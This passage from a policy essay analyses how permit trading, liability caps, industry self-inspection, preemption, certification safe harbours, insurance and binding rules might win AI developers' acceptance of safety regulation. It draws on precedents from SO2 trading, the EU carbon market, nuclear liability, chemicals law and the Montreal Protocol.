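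The states with the most to lose did badly in the second phase. Compared with the average of three simpler formulas, West Virginia received 18% fewer permits and Pennsylvania 14% fewer, while California received three times as many. Some coal states may have preferred early permits and help for miners. But the pattern suggests that free permits kept a majority together after the strongest opponents had lost their power to block the law, rather than winning those opponents' consent. In terms of the acceptance condition, the chance of a costly law rose first, which reduced the concessions needed for a deal.

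### What the program achieved

Between 1990 and 2004, power plants' emissions fell from 15.9 million to 10.2 million tons, although coal-fired generation grew by 25%. Emissions fell below the permanent cap in 2007 and reached 5.1 million tons by 2010. Schmalensee and Stavins report nearly 100% compliance and estimate that trading cost 15% to 90% less than more prescriptive rules would have, depending on which rules are compared. They cite estimates that the program cost $0.5 billion to $2 billion a year and produced annual benefits of $59 billion to $116 billion. More than 95% of the benefits came from better human health, which Congress had barely considered.

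About a third of the early reductions came from railway deregulation rather than trading. Railways had become free to set their own prices around 1980, which made low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana much cheaper in the Midwest. The scrubber bonus may also have raised costs, since it rewarded a technology that was often more expensive than switching to low-sulphur coal, but it did not undo the cap.

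Tightening the program was harder than running it. Scientists learned that fine particles from sulphur dioxide were far deadlier than legislators had known, but the 1990 law gave the EPA no power to lower the cap. In 2005 the agency tried to do so under another part of the Clean Air Act, by requiring plants in many eastern states to surrender extra permits for each ton. Three years later a federal court struck down that rule because the Act obliges each state to stop pollution that spoils a neighbour's air, and unlimited trading between states could not guarantee that. Permits fell from $315 to $115 on the day of the ruling. At the 2012 auction they sold for 56 cents, because new limits for individual states had removed most of the demand for them.

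### The price of generosity in Europe

The EU's carbon market, launched in 2005, also began with free permits. In its first three years, governments issued more than 2.2 billion a year, about 60% of them to power companies. A main purpose was to win the support of large emitters, according to *CO2 cost pass-through and windfall profits in the power sector* (Sijm, Neuhoff and Chen, 2006). Many of the companies made large profits under the scheme.

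A free permit still has a cost, because a company that uses it can't sell it. A typical coal plant emits 0.85 tonnes of carbon dioxide for each megawatt-hour of electricity. At €20 a tonne, producing that electricity uses up permits worth €17, so the owner will run the plant only if the price of electricity covers their value. When a coal plant is the most expensive one needed to meet demand, it sets the market price, and every seller receives €17 more per megawatt-hour. The coal plant's owner paid nothing for the permits and keeps the €17. A nuclear plant needs no permits and also gains €17, so auctioning the permits would have removed only part of the windfall.

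Sijm and colleagues estimated that power companies in Germany and the Netherlands passed on 60% to 100% of the permits' cost. They assumed that fuel and carbon prices explain all the movement in electricity prices. But in late 2005 electricity prices kept rising while carbon costs were roughly steady, so something else was also raising them. Point Carbon (2008) forecast windfalls of €23 billion to €71 billion in five countries between 2008 and 2012, assuming permit prices of €21 to €32.

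American legislators had not expected free permits to produce windfalls, because in 1990 regulators set electricity prices according to utilities' costs, and a utility could not charge customers for permits it had received free. European companies sold power in liberalised markets, where they could charge customers for the value of free permits. From 2013 the EU made power companies buy most of their permits, with exceptions to help some poorer member states modernise their power plants.

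Manufacturers kept free permits for longer, because legislators feared that factories would move to countries without a carbon price. They too seem to have gained. Carbon Market Watch's *The Phantom Leakage* (2021) estimates industry's extra profits at up to €50 billion between 2008 and 2019, including about €16 billion for iron and steel. Carbon Market Watch is a campaign group, but a study by the consultancy CE Delft, *Additional profits of sectors and firms from the EU ETS 2008-2019*, also found that most of the gain came from passing carbon costs on to customers. The amount passed on is an estimate, because nobody can directly observe how much of the price of steel is due to carbon.

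Under current law, free permits for industries covered by the EU's carbon levy on imports shrink in steps from 2026 and end in 2034. In July 2026 the European Commission proposed delaying the end date to 2038, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes ETS reform to ease industry's decarbonization burden* (2026). The proposal would also slow the yearly cut in the emissions cap from 4.4% to 3.7% after 2030 and 1.7% after 2035. CNA's *EU reforms carbon market under pressure from industry* (2026) adds that companies could use international carbon credits from 2036.

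Parliament and the member states must still approve the proposal. In *EU ETS amendments*, a critique from the climate group Sandbag, Neder (2026) objects that both the Commission and Parliament's lead negotiator would increase free permits and weaken the system. By November, Euronews' *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened* (2026) was reporting a risk to the EU's climate target for 2040. The proposal does attach conditions to free permits, which are worth tens of billions of euros a year, according to Clean Air Task Force's *EU Emissions Trading System* (2026).

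Giving permits away does not weaken a cap while the cap is fixed. But companies with free permits have a valuable asset to defend, and when legislators reopen the law, they can change the number of free permits and the size of the cap in the same deal.

### How few free permits might be enough

The windfalls suggest that governments gave away far more permits than they needed to. In the two-plant example, if the government sold all 40 permits at $400 each, the owners would pay $16,000 for them and $4,000 for the cuts. Suppose higher prices let them recover 90% of that $20,000 from customers. They would then lose $2,000, which five free permits would cover. If all 40 permits were free, the owners would end up $14,000 richer than before the law.

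In *Neutralizing the Adverse Industry Impacts of CO2 Abatement Policies*, Bovenberg and Goulder (2000) used a model of the American economy to calculate how many free permits would hold fossil fuel companies' share values steady under a carbon price. A price of $25 a ton would have lowered the value of coal companies by about 28%. To prevent such losses, the government needed to give away only 4.3% of permits in the coal industry and 15% in oil and gas. Coal companies' permits would have cost $119 billion over time, but their shareholders stood to lose only $4.9 billion because buyers of coal bore over 90% of the carbon price even in the short run. A permanent free allowance equal to half of first-year emissions would have made coal companies about seven times as valuable.

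These shares come from a simulation and protect only fuel producers. Oil refiners and electric utilities would still have lost money without separate help. The model is also built on competitive markets and workers who change industries easily, so it leaves out the miners who mattered so much in 1990. Bovenberg and Goulder caution that protecting profits may not be enough to make a policy politically feasible.

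Lawmakers can still use the result to check the compensation companies ask for. The relevant figure is the loss that remains after a company raises its prices, which can be much smaller than its compliance costs. An AI developer could pass on more of the cost if its rivals faced the same duty, and less if customers could switch to an exempt competitor, so the right compensation depends on the market as well as the rule.

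### What AI developers could trade

Trading needs a unit that a regulator can measure, and harms that add up across companies. Sulphur dioxide nearly met both conditions. Monitors measured emissions in tons, and a ton cut at one plant largely made up for a ton emitted at another, though the 2008 ruling showed that location still mattered.

Many dangers from AI don't add up in this way. If a regulator let two developers' models comply with an average of 1% of requests for help with a biological weapon, one model could comply with 2% and the other with none, and an attacker would use the first. The harm depends mostly on the worst model available, so one model's pass can't offset another's failure. The same goes for protecting weights from theft, since thieves need only one badly guarded copy. Duties to test models, secure them and hold back dangerous ones therefore have to bind every developer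 separately.

Training compute has the clearest unit of anything developers might trade, and existing laws already count the operations used in training. To slow frontier development, a government could issue permits for the total operations used to train frontier models each year and let that total grow slowly. But frontier progress depends more on the largest training run than on the total. If five developers each held permits for 2 × 10²⁷ operations, one could buy the others' permits and train a model with 10²⁸. The total would be unchanged, but the largest run would be five times the size of any that a developer could have managed without trading. The government would therefore also need to set a limit on each run that developers could not exceed by buying permits.

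Free allocation would also be awkward. If developers expected permits in proportion to their past computing power, they would have a reason to train larger models before the law took effect. Sijm and colleagues describe a similar incentive for European power companies, which had reason to keep output high if current emissions would count towards future permits. Congress avoided the problem by using fuel records that were already several years old. That would be hard to copy for AI because the energy used to train frontier models has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2020, according to figures in *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026). At that rate, a baseline five years old would record about one-eightieth of current use and would leave out newer developers.

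Bornstein and Bedi propose a permit market for AI, but their aims are to make AI more efficient, reduce its emissions and help academics and small companies compete. Their scheme would limit the power that companies use to run models for customers. It would exempt training, because they think a cap on all computing would be unrealistic and harm research.

Under their plan, a company would receive free permits equal to its computation multiplied by a benchmark for power per operation and by an adjustment factor that regulators could raise or lower. If the benchmark were one unit of power per unit of computation and the factor were one, a company that does 100 units of computation would receive 100 permits. If it needed only 80 units of power, it could sell the other 20 permits to a less efficient rival. The permits are free so that AI companies don't move abroad.

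They also prove, within a simple model, that trading reduces computation. A company chooses an amount of computation, x, that balances better performance against cost:

x = (k ÷ (a + b))^(1/(k + 1))

Here a is the cost of each operation, b is the price of the permit it needs, and k describes how quickly performance improves with more computation. If k and a are both 1, a permit price of 3 cuts computation by half. The number of free permits doesn't appear in the formula, so, as with the two power plants, free permits change a company's wealth but not its best choice.

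That result assumes that the number of free permits is fixed for a single year. But under the proposed formula, a company that does more computation earns more permits later, which weakens its reason to cut back. The scheme could make each operation use less power while total computation kept growing. Even if it worked as intended, it would do little about catastrophic risk, since a model that runs on less electricity is just as able to help with a weapon. Among the alternatives in Bornstein and Bedi's survey, a refundable deposit addresses safety more directly. A developer would pay it up front and get it back with interest if its model had caused no safety problems after a set time. Developers would not trade these obligations, because each would be responsible for its own model.

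**Shared testing.** Contributions to common tests are better suited to trading, because a test is equally useful whoever builds it. A good test for dangerous biological knowledge is expensive to build, but many developers can use it. A law could require each large developer to supply a quota of such tests, or of expert evaluators' time, and let those that exceed their quota sell credits to the others. Developers with strong safety teams would gain from selling credits, which might lead them to support the duty.

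The quota would have to count work delivered rather than dollars spent, because trading saves money only if some developers can meet the same quota for less. Developers might then deliver poor work to fill the quota, much as companies filed thousands of registrations with poor data under the EU's chemicals law. An independent body would therefore need to check each test before granting credit for it. A credit should also never excuse a developer from having its own models tested.

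Published safety research can help every developer, so it matters less which company does it. But there is no good unit for trading it. Papers vary enormously in value, often nobody knows a paper's value for years, and a company can relabel ordinary product work as safety research. If lawmakers measured research by spending instead, they would again lose the gains from trade. A levy on large developers that paid for outside research would be simpler and would give the companies less say over what counts.

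## The case for legal protection and guaranteed roles

Like a free permit, legal protection is worth money to a company and costs the government little. In exchange, the developer accepts checks that it might otherwise have fought. But if a law stops people from suing a developer after an accident, they bear the loss themselves unless another fund covers it. Besides limiting damages, lawmakers can offer a company one national rule in place of many, or a formal part in supervision.

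### What certainty is worth

Much of a developer's legal risk in the United States comes from tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, mostly in state courts. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues that such lawsuits are a poor way to govern frontier development, because judges and juries with no particular expertise would write the first real safety standards in whichever cases reached them. One bad ruling could set the industry back by months. American manufacturers faced this problem in the 1980s, when liability became so unpredictable that makers of vaccines and aircraft struggled to buy insurance.

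A company might prefer a strict rule to a lax one if the strict rule protects it from lawsuits. Suppose a developer has a 5% chance each year of causing an accident that leads to a $5 billion verdict, an expected cost of $250 million a year. A lax rule that costs $50 million a year to follow and leaves the lawsuits in place brings the total to $300 million. A strict rule that costs $200 million a year but protects the company from lawsuits would be cheaper. The company may value the protection even more than this suggests, because a single $5 billion verdict could bankrupt it.

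What the public gets from the bargain depends on how well the strict rule works. If the rule cuts the chance of an accident to 1%, the expected harm falls from $250 million to $50 million a year. But the victims now bear that $50 million themselves, whereas the company used to compensate them in full. If the rule prevents no accidents, they bear all $250 million.

A single rule is valuable to a company even without protection from lawsuits, because the company can build one testing process and use it everywhere. OpenAI (2025) asked California to avoid requirements that duplicated or contradicted those of other democracies. It later said that a "de facto national standard" built from matching state laws should include published safety frameworks, incident reports and independent audits. The inclusion of audits suggests that OpenAI wanted consistency more than leniency.

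### The cap on nuclear liability

In the 1950s, American utilities and reactor makers told Congress that they would not build nuclear plants if one accident could ruin them. Private insurers formed pools that offered $60 million of cover per plant, a record amount. A 1957 study for the Atomic Energy Commission estimated that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act the same year. The government added $500 million to the private cover, and the Act capped total liability for an accident at the combined $560 million, 8% of the property damage in the study's worst case.

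Congress later moved the burden from taxpayers to the industry. Since 1975 every reactor owner has had to commit money to cover accidents at other owners' plants. A plant now carries $500 million of ordinary insurance. If the damage exceeds that, each of the country's roughly 95 reactors owes up to about $166 million, payable in yearly instalments, which brings the total available to over $16 billion. In 2024 Congress extended the Act to 2065.

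A 1966 amendment also helped victims. After a sufficiently serious accident, operators give up most of their legal defences, so victims do not have to prove that anyone was careless. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decided that the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 did not qualify. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs for that accident, far below the cap.

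Critics call the cap a subsidy, because without it an operator would have to buy much more insurance or carry the risk itself. The subsidy's value depends on the odds of a disaster that the United States has never had. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated it at less than 1% of the cost of electricity from a new plant. But the damage from such a disaster could far exceed the cap. Japan's government estimated in 2016 that the Fukushima accident would cost about ¥21.5 trillion, then around $190 billion, including the clean-up. Congress has promised to consider further compensation for damage above the cap, but it has not said how much there would be or who would pay.

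The cap applies even to a careless operator, but operators still have reasons to be careful because the NRC can close a plant and an accident destroys the operator's own property. The owners of Three Mile Island lost a reactor after three months of commercial service and faced a clean-up costing about $1 billion. An AI developer whose model helps someone make a weapon still has a working model. A similar cap would therefore weaken an AI developer's incentive to take care more than it weakens a nuclear operator's.

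### Operators who inspect one another

After Three Mile Island, utilities also recognized that one company's accident could turn the public against all of them. In December 1979 they opened the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), to which every American nuclear operator belongs. About every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers on loan from other utilities spends roughly two weeks at each plant and grades it from 1 to 5. Chief executives learn one another's grades in private. The utilities' jointly owned insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums.

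Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, cites INPO as evidence that an industry can develop a safety culture before regulators demand one. INPO's standards did go beyond the NRC's, but INPO relied on the NRC's existing power to shut plants. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its complaints to the company's directors, and the top executives left in 1988.

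Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to less than one by 2000. The NRC tightened its own supervision over the same period, so INPO does not deserve all the credit. Neither body noticed acid eating through the steel reactor lid at Davis-Besse in Ohio. Workers found the hole in 2002, when only a thin lining still held back the pressure.

INPO keeps its reports secret, and in 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold the copies it received. Secrecy encourages plant staff to admit mistakes, but it also prevents the public from judging the inspections.

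AI developers would find this kind of inspection harder to accept. In 1979 most utilities had regional monopolies and lost little by showing their methods to an engineer from another state. OpenAI and Anthropic sell to the same customers and already fear that outside evaluators could carry secrets to rivals. Ball adds that companies could break antitrust law by sharing safety information directly, so they would need an intermediary. A workable version might use permanent inspectors instead of staff on loan from competitors, although this would lose some of the expertise and peer pressure that made INPO effective. It would also need a regulator able to act when a developer ignored a bad grade.

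### One national law for chemicals

By 2016 American chemical companies faced a growing number of state restrictions. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had so little power under a 1976 law that it had failed to ban even asbestos. The American Chemistry Council, the industry's main lobby, supported a reform that gave the EPA much more power, and the House of Representatives passed it by 403 votes to 12.

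The EPA now had to review existing chemicals by fixed deadlines, with at least 20 high-priority reviews under way by the end of 2019. It had to judge whether a chemical was dangerous without considering the cost of restricting it, and could weigh costs only when choosing the restrictions. It could also charge companies fees and order them to run tests. A company that wanted to make a new chemical had to wait for the agency to make a finding about the risk, whereas before it could start if the EPA raised no objection within 90 days.

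Companies gained preemption of some state restrictions. Once the EPA restricts a chemical or finds that it poses no unreasonable risk, states generally cannot add restrictions on the uses and risks that the agency reviewed. For most chemicals, states must also hold off on new restrictions during the review. But their older restrictions survived, and a state can act again if the EPA misses its deadline.

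The EPA finished only one of the first ten reviews on time. It issued the first resulting rule, a ban on the only form of asbestos that companies still imported, in March 2024, almost eight years after the law passed. In 2019 a federal court also found that the agency had wrongly excluded old uses, such as asbestos already in buildings, from its reviews. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2023 that the EPA typically completed fewer than 10% of its reviews of new chemicals within 90 days. Companies that had wanted certainty complained that their products were held up waiting for review.

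Preemption therefore helped win the industry's support for a stronger law, but Congress did not ensure that the agency could carry out that law. An AI regulator that had to approve each frontier model could have the same problem, and a delay of months would cost a developer far more than it costs most chemical makers. The return of power to the states is worth copying. Developers would have a reason to lobby for a well-funded regulator if preemption took effect only when a federal regulator had finished its work, and lapsed when the regulator fell behind. If preemption took effect as soon as the law passed, they would gain more from a weak regulator.

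### Certification in return for protection

Under Ball's proposal, a government commission would license private bodies to write AI safety standards and audit developers every year. Joining would be voluntary, but a developer that earned a certificate would have a safe harbour from tort claims over other people's misuse of its models. If a fraudster used a certified developer's model to cheat someone, for example, the victim could sue the fraudster but not the developer.

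Ball argues that AI is becoming a foundation for everything else, like electricity or the telephone network, and nobody can sue a power company because a criminal used electricity. But a developer that hosts its own model can often tell what its customers are doing with it, while a power company cannot. Ball's own list of useful safeguards includes monitoring for illicit requests and protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions. Lawsuits over misuse would penalise developers for neglecting those safeguards, so under Ball's plan the certifier would have to press developers to maintain them instead.

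Developers would still face some legal pressure. The shield would not cover a developer that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It also would not cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, so it would not have protected OpenAI from claims over the Hugging Face breach. Consumer protection and civil rights laws would continue to apply.

The certifiers would compete for customers, which could tempt them to be lenient. Ball proposes that the commission cancel the licence of a negligent certifier, which would end protection for every developer it had certified. Developers would then have a reason to avoid a lax certifier, even if it had gone easy on them. Ball calls this a blunt instrument. With only a handful of frontier developers, most of them might use the same certifier, and the commission might hesitate to strip protection from the careful ones because of a rival's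 accident. If developers expected it to hesitate, they would have much less reason to avoid lax certifiers.

### How California's bill lost its shield

A California bill, SB 813, initially proposed a similar but broader legal protection. Its sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier, and Ball was a fellow there. The March 2025 version made certification a complete defence against claims for injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), this amounted to "near total immunity" and would have covered businesses that used a certified product as well as its developer.

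The committee imagined a company that notices serious faults in the certified software of its self-driving cars but deploys the cars anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could sue neither the company nor the developer. Businesses would even have a reason not to look for faults, because faults they did not know about could not make their conduct intentional. Consumer lawyers pointed out that courts could already consider compliance with good standards, and argued that victims should not lose their rights because of bad ones.

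The bill's author, state senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the immunity with a rebuttable presumption. Courts would assume that the developer of a certified model had taken due care unless someone produced evidence that it had not. By January 2026 the bill's main provisions no longer included any legal protection. TechNet, a trade association that had opposed the bill from the start, now complained that the bill lacked "clear incentives", according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026).

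Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version of SB 813 on 9 September 2026. Its text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 2028 to set criteria for independent verifiers, but does not require developers to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that the system underwent a qualifying audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The law also guarantees companies a role by requiring the agency to set up working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies, as well as safety experts.

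*California enacts new AI auditing laws* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced its support for SB 813 on the day Newsom signed it, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that the bill could add to regulatory fragmentation. OpenAI evidently did not need immunity to support the bill. But the final law imposes no costly duty on developers, so OpenAI's support is little evidence of what developers would want in return for accepting one.

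Illinois is a better test. OpenAI testified in favour of a bill there, SB 3444, that would have shielded developers from liability for catastrophes. In May 2026 it disavowed the shield and, along with Anthropic, backed a stronger bill that required outside audits (Miller, *It's just a bill*, 2026). The governor signed that bill in July (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). Both companies accepted mandatory audits without a liability shield, though neither had to accept a regulator that could block its models.

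### Insurers as regulators

Insurance can restore some of the pressure that a liability cap removes, if the law requires companies to buy it. Insurers can charge more for risky behaviour, inspect their customers and refuse to pay when a customer breaks the terms. But an insured company has less to lose from an accident, an effect economists call moral hazard. Trout (2025), who works for an AI insurance company, argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts outweigh this effect.

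Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage, but would go bankrupt after paying $2 billion. A safeguard that costs $20 million a year would halve the risk. Without insurance, the developer's expected loss is $20 million a year, because it can never pay more than $2 billion. The safeguard would save it $10 million a year, which is less than the safeguard costs, so the developer does not buy it.

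If the law requires a developer to insure the full $10 billion, a fair premium is $100 million. The safeguard cuts the premium to $50 million, which makes it worth buying. This works only if the insurer can tell whether the safeguard is in place. Otherwise, the developer pays the same premium with or without it and has even less incentive to be careful than before the insurance requirement.

Insurers do not always do this job well. Trout notes that some have charged too little to win customers, and that others have encouraged box-ticking or helped clients hide information. Trout recommends requiring insurance only for catastrophic risks from a few major developers. These developers would preferably share one specialised, jointly owned insurer, as the nuclear utilities do. A developer could not insure itself through its own subsidiary.

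A shared insurer would have no rival to undercut it, and each developer would have a stake in the others' behaviour. The insurer would still have to price disasters with almost no record of losses. It would also depend on the courts, because a developer that nobody can sue has no liability to insure. A law that gave developers full immunity but required them to buy insurance would therefore not work unless the insurance paid victims directly up to a fixed limit, as in the nuclear case.

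### Faster contracts and other rewards

Governments can reward developers for safety while leaving victims' rights intact. Arbel proposes that the US government offer developers with strong safety records priority in procurement, faster security clearances, simpler compliance and access to government data. Customers could get a tax credit, perhaps 10%, for using certified models, which would also attract foreign developers that American rules cannot easily reach. A separate credit would pay for safety research. Arbel notes that OpenAI publicly committed a fifth of its secured computing power to a safety team but gave the team 1% or 2%.

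As an example of what recognition can do, Arbel cites a federal programme for employers with good workplace safety. Members have injury rates about half their industry's average. But safe workplaces are more likely to apply and to qualify, so the comparison does not show how many injuries the programme itself prevents.

A developer would remain liable for accidents, so a reward would add to the pressure from liability instead of replacing it. However, a company could always turn the reward down. In the earlier example of a thirty-day delay that cost $300 million, a contract worth $50 million in profit would not persuade a developer to wait. A reward could easily cover the cost of tests or paperwork, though. The government would have to check what it was paying for, since research that makes a model safer often also makes it more capable, and developers already have strong reasons to fund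 capability research.

### One accident under three safe harbours

Safe harbours differ mainly in what a developer can do without losing protection. In a hypothetical case, a certified developer is selling a model. In March, an employee finds a way past the filter that blocks help with chemical weapons. The managers put off the $5 million repair and do not tell the certifier. In June, a customer uses the flaw to make a chemical weapon that seriously injures 120 people, and the victims sue the developer for $600 million.

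Under the full immunity in the original SB 813, the victims would lose their lawsuit because the model was certified when they were hurt and the managers did not intend the attack. The developer would save $5 million and pay the victims nothing.

Illinois's SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would have given the victims a slightly better chance, because its shield did not cover recklessness. They would have had to prove, mostly from the developer's own files, that the developer was reckless to ignore the flaw. The developer also had to publish a safety protocol and follow it, but only before release, so breaking it in March would not have removed the developer's protection. The shield applied to weapons attacks only if they killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did at least $1 billion of damage. If this attack had fallen below both thresholds, ordinary liability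 would have applied.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, objected that developers would get near-total protection in return for a very weak requirement (quoted in Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*).

Under a **rebuttable presumption of due care**, the court starts by assuming that the developer was careful. If the victims obtain the employee's March report, they can overturn that assumption, and the case goes ahead as an ordinary negligence claim with the $600 million at risk again. Victims who sue for negligence already have to prove carelessness, so a presumption that any good contrary evidence can defeat helps a developer only modestly. It may end weak cases sooner and impress a jury. Ball offers the presumption as a softer alternative to the full safe harbour, and accepts that some companies would then probably decline to join.

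To keep its legal protection, a certified developer could be required to report any serious flaw to its certifier within a few days and repair it on an agreed schedule. If it failed to report the flaw or missed the repair schedule, it would lose its protection from the date of the breach, and victims could sue as if it had never had a certificate. If it reported the flaw and started the repair on time, it would keep its protection even if an attack came before the repair was finished.

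This design rewards the developer for disclosing a problem when it is most tempted to hide it. Suppose the managers in March see a 5% chance of such an attack, and a 50% chance that their silence would be discovered after it. Hiding the flaw then has an expected cost of $15 million, three times the price of the repair. Under the original SB 813, the expected cost of hiding it would have been zero.

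The two weaker forms of protection give similar results in this case because the developer knew about the flaw. They differ when a developer is careless but honest.

| What the developer did | Full immunity | Rebuttable presumption | Protection lost on concealment or breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the flaw and hid it | Protected | Liable if victims get the evidence | Liable if victims get the evidence |
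| Missed the flaw through careless testing, but hid nothing | Protected | Liable if victims prove carelessness | Protected, unless the carelessness was gross or broke the standard |
| Tested well and could not have found it | Protected | Not liable | Protected |

The second row contains most of what the third design would offer developers. They would no longer have to worry that a jury might later call an honest mistake negligence. The public would give up its claims over those mistakes in return for earlier warning of flaws. That trade is reasonable only if the certifier sets high standards and reads the reports. Victims would also need access to the developer's records, because a condition against concealment has little effect if they can't discover what was concealed.

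In the third row, the victims get nothing from the developer under any of the designs, or under ordinary negligence law. A compensation pool like the nuclear one could pay them without proof of fault. If five developers shared the $600 million equally, each would owe $120 million, and four of them would be paying for a rival's accident. Developers would therefore want the certifier to be strict with everyone. The pool could reclaim the full amount from any member that had hidden a flaw or broken the standard, so that a careless developer couldn't pass most of its costs to the others.

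## The case for a rule that binds every rival

Competition can make developers want strict rules for one another even if they don't share a compensation pool. A company may be willing to test its models carefully but afraid of losing customers to a rival that doesn't. If a rule makes the rival test too, the company may accept the rule without any exemption, payment or legal shield.

### Why two companies might both want the rule

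Suppose two developers, A and B, compete for a market worth $1 billion a year in profit. Each can test its models carefully, which costs $50 million a year, or rush. If both make the same choice, they split the market equally. If only one rushes, it gets $700 million and the careful one gets $300 million. Each company that rushes also risks a serious accident that would turn customers against the whole industry, and that risk costs A and B an expected $100 million a year each.

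| Yearly profit | B tests carefully | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests carefully** | A $450 million, B $450 million | A $150 million, B $600 million |
| **A rushes** | A $600 million, B $150 million | A $300 million, B $300 million |

A earns $150 million more by rushing, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both rush and earn $300 million each, although each would earn $450 million if both were careful. A mutual promise doesn't solve the problem, because each company gains by breaking it. But if a law imposes a $200 million fine for rushing and the regulator catches every breach, a company that rushes alone earns $400 million, less than the $450 million it would earn by being careful.

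The rule raises each company's profit by $150 million a year. This makes its cost in the acceptance condition negative, so both companies should accept it even without a threat of tougher laws.

This result depends on a regulator that can detect breaches and punish them heavily enough. To outweigh a $150 million gain, the fine must exceed $600 million if inspectors catch one breach in four, and $1.5 billion if they catch one in ten.

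A strong rival that the rule doesn't cover can also make the rule a bad deal for A and B. If testing drives customers to that rival and each company loses more than $150 million a year in profit as a result, both are better off with no rule. The rival's accidents don't affect this choice, because they would hurt A and B whether or not the two companies tested.

The companies must also lose enough from accidents themselves to support the rule. Binding them both removes the fear of falling behind, but it doesn't give them a reason to prevent harm to other people. If each company that rushed cost both of them only $20 million, each would earn $460 million if both rushed and $450 million if both tested. They would then oppose the rule, even if an accident would do enormous damage to everyone else.

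### How DuPont came to support a ban

A well-known example of an industry accepting a rule that binds every company in it involves chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which blocks most of the sun's ultraviolet radiation.

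DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. It said the theory that CFCs damage the ozone layer was unproven, but in 1975 it promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making them if reputable evidence showed a danger to health. In 1978 the US government banned CFCs in most spray cans, which accounted for about half of American use. Most European countries didn't follow, so American producers lost sales that their European competitors kept.

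In 1980 the EPA considered limiting the remaining uses. DuPont helped organise the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a coalition of producers and users that opposed the plan. After Ronald Reagan became president, the EPA let the plan lapse and DuPont largely stopped looking for substitutes. The likely substitutes would have cost several times as much as CFCs, and customers had no reason to pay more.

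In May 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. An environmental group's lawsuit had forced the EPA to set a date for deciding whether to regulate CFCs, so American producers faced another rule that might not bind their foreign rivals. In September 1986 the Alliance and DuPont announced support for an international limit. A year later 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrialised countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s.

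DuPont still opposed a complete ban. On 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, told three senators that the evidence did not show a need for dramatic cuts. On 15 March a panel organised by NASA reported that ozone had thinned over the Northern Hemisphere as well. Nine days later DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs.

*There's Money in the Air* (James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe, 1997) argues that DuPont expected to gain from a ban on CFCs. CFCs had become a commodity with thin profits, and DuPont believed its research would give it an advantage in selling specialised substitutes at higher prices. A ban would create customers for those substitutes. An international ban would also cover DuPont's European competitors.

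That interest probably mattered, but it doesn't explain the timing. DuPont was already strong in research in 1980, when it fought controls. By 1986 an American rule was much more likely, and the scientific findings of 1988 then made opposition to controls hard to defend. DuPont also had relatively little to lose, since CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue. By contrast, frontier models are most of what OpenAI and Anthropic sell, and neither has a substitute to offer while it holds a model back.

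The Protocol addressed the risk that rivals would stay outside it. It took effect only after ratification by at least 11 parties that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's use of the chemicals it controlled. From 1990 members could not import CFCs from countries that had not joined. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the richer members created a fund to help them. The fund started at $160 million for three years and would grow to $240 million if China and India joined, which both soon did.

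Air samples could also reveal breaches. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of one banned CFC had risen by about a quarter since 2012. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese government cracked down. Air samples can't reveal a secret AI training run, so an AI rule would need inspectors or records of computer use instead.

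### The refrigerant law of 2020

Many of the substitutes were hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't damage ozone but can warm the climate thousands of times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. In December 2020 Congress passed the American Innovation and Manufacturing Act, which cuts their production and import in steps to 15% of the earlier level by 2036. Donald Trump signed it as part of a large spending bill.

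Much of the industry had lobbied for the law. Chemours, which DuPont had spun off in 2015, and its competitor Honeywell had invested in the next generation of refrigerants. Equipment makers wanted one national schedule because several states had started writing their own. The bill's lead sponsors were senators from Louisiana, where Honeywell had built a plant for the new chemicals, and Delaware, where Chemours has its headquarters.

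A company needs permits to make or import HFCs, and the EPA gave most of these permits away based on the average of each company's three highest years of activity between 2011 and 2019. Because imports need permits too, an American producer can't lose its market to cheap HFCs from a foreign factory that ignores the limits. But the formula gave established companies a valuable asset that a newcomer would have to buy.

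The law therefore combined equal treatment with two other rewards, free permits and a larger market for patented products. Its passage is good evidence that companies will accept a steep cut when they get all three. It is much weaker evidence on whether equal treatment alone would have been enough.

### Rules that hurt rivals more

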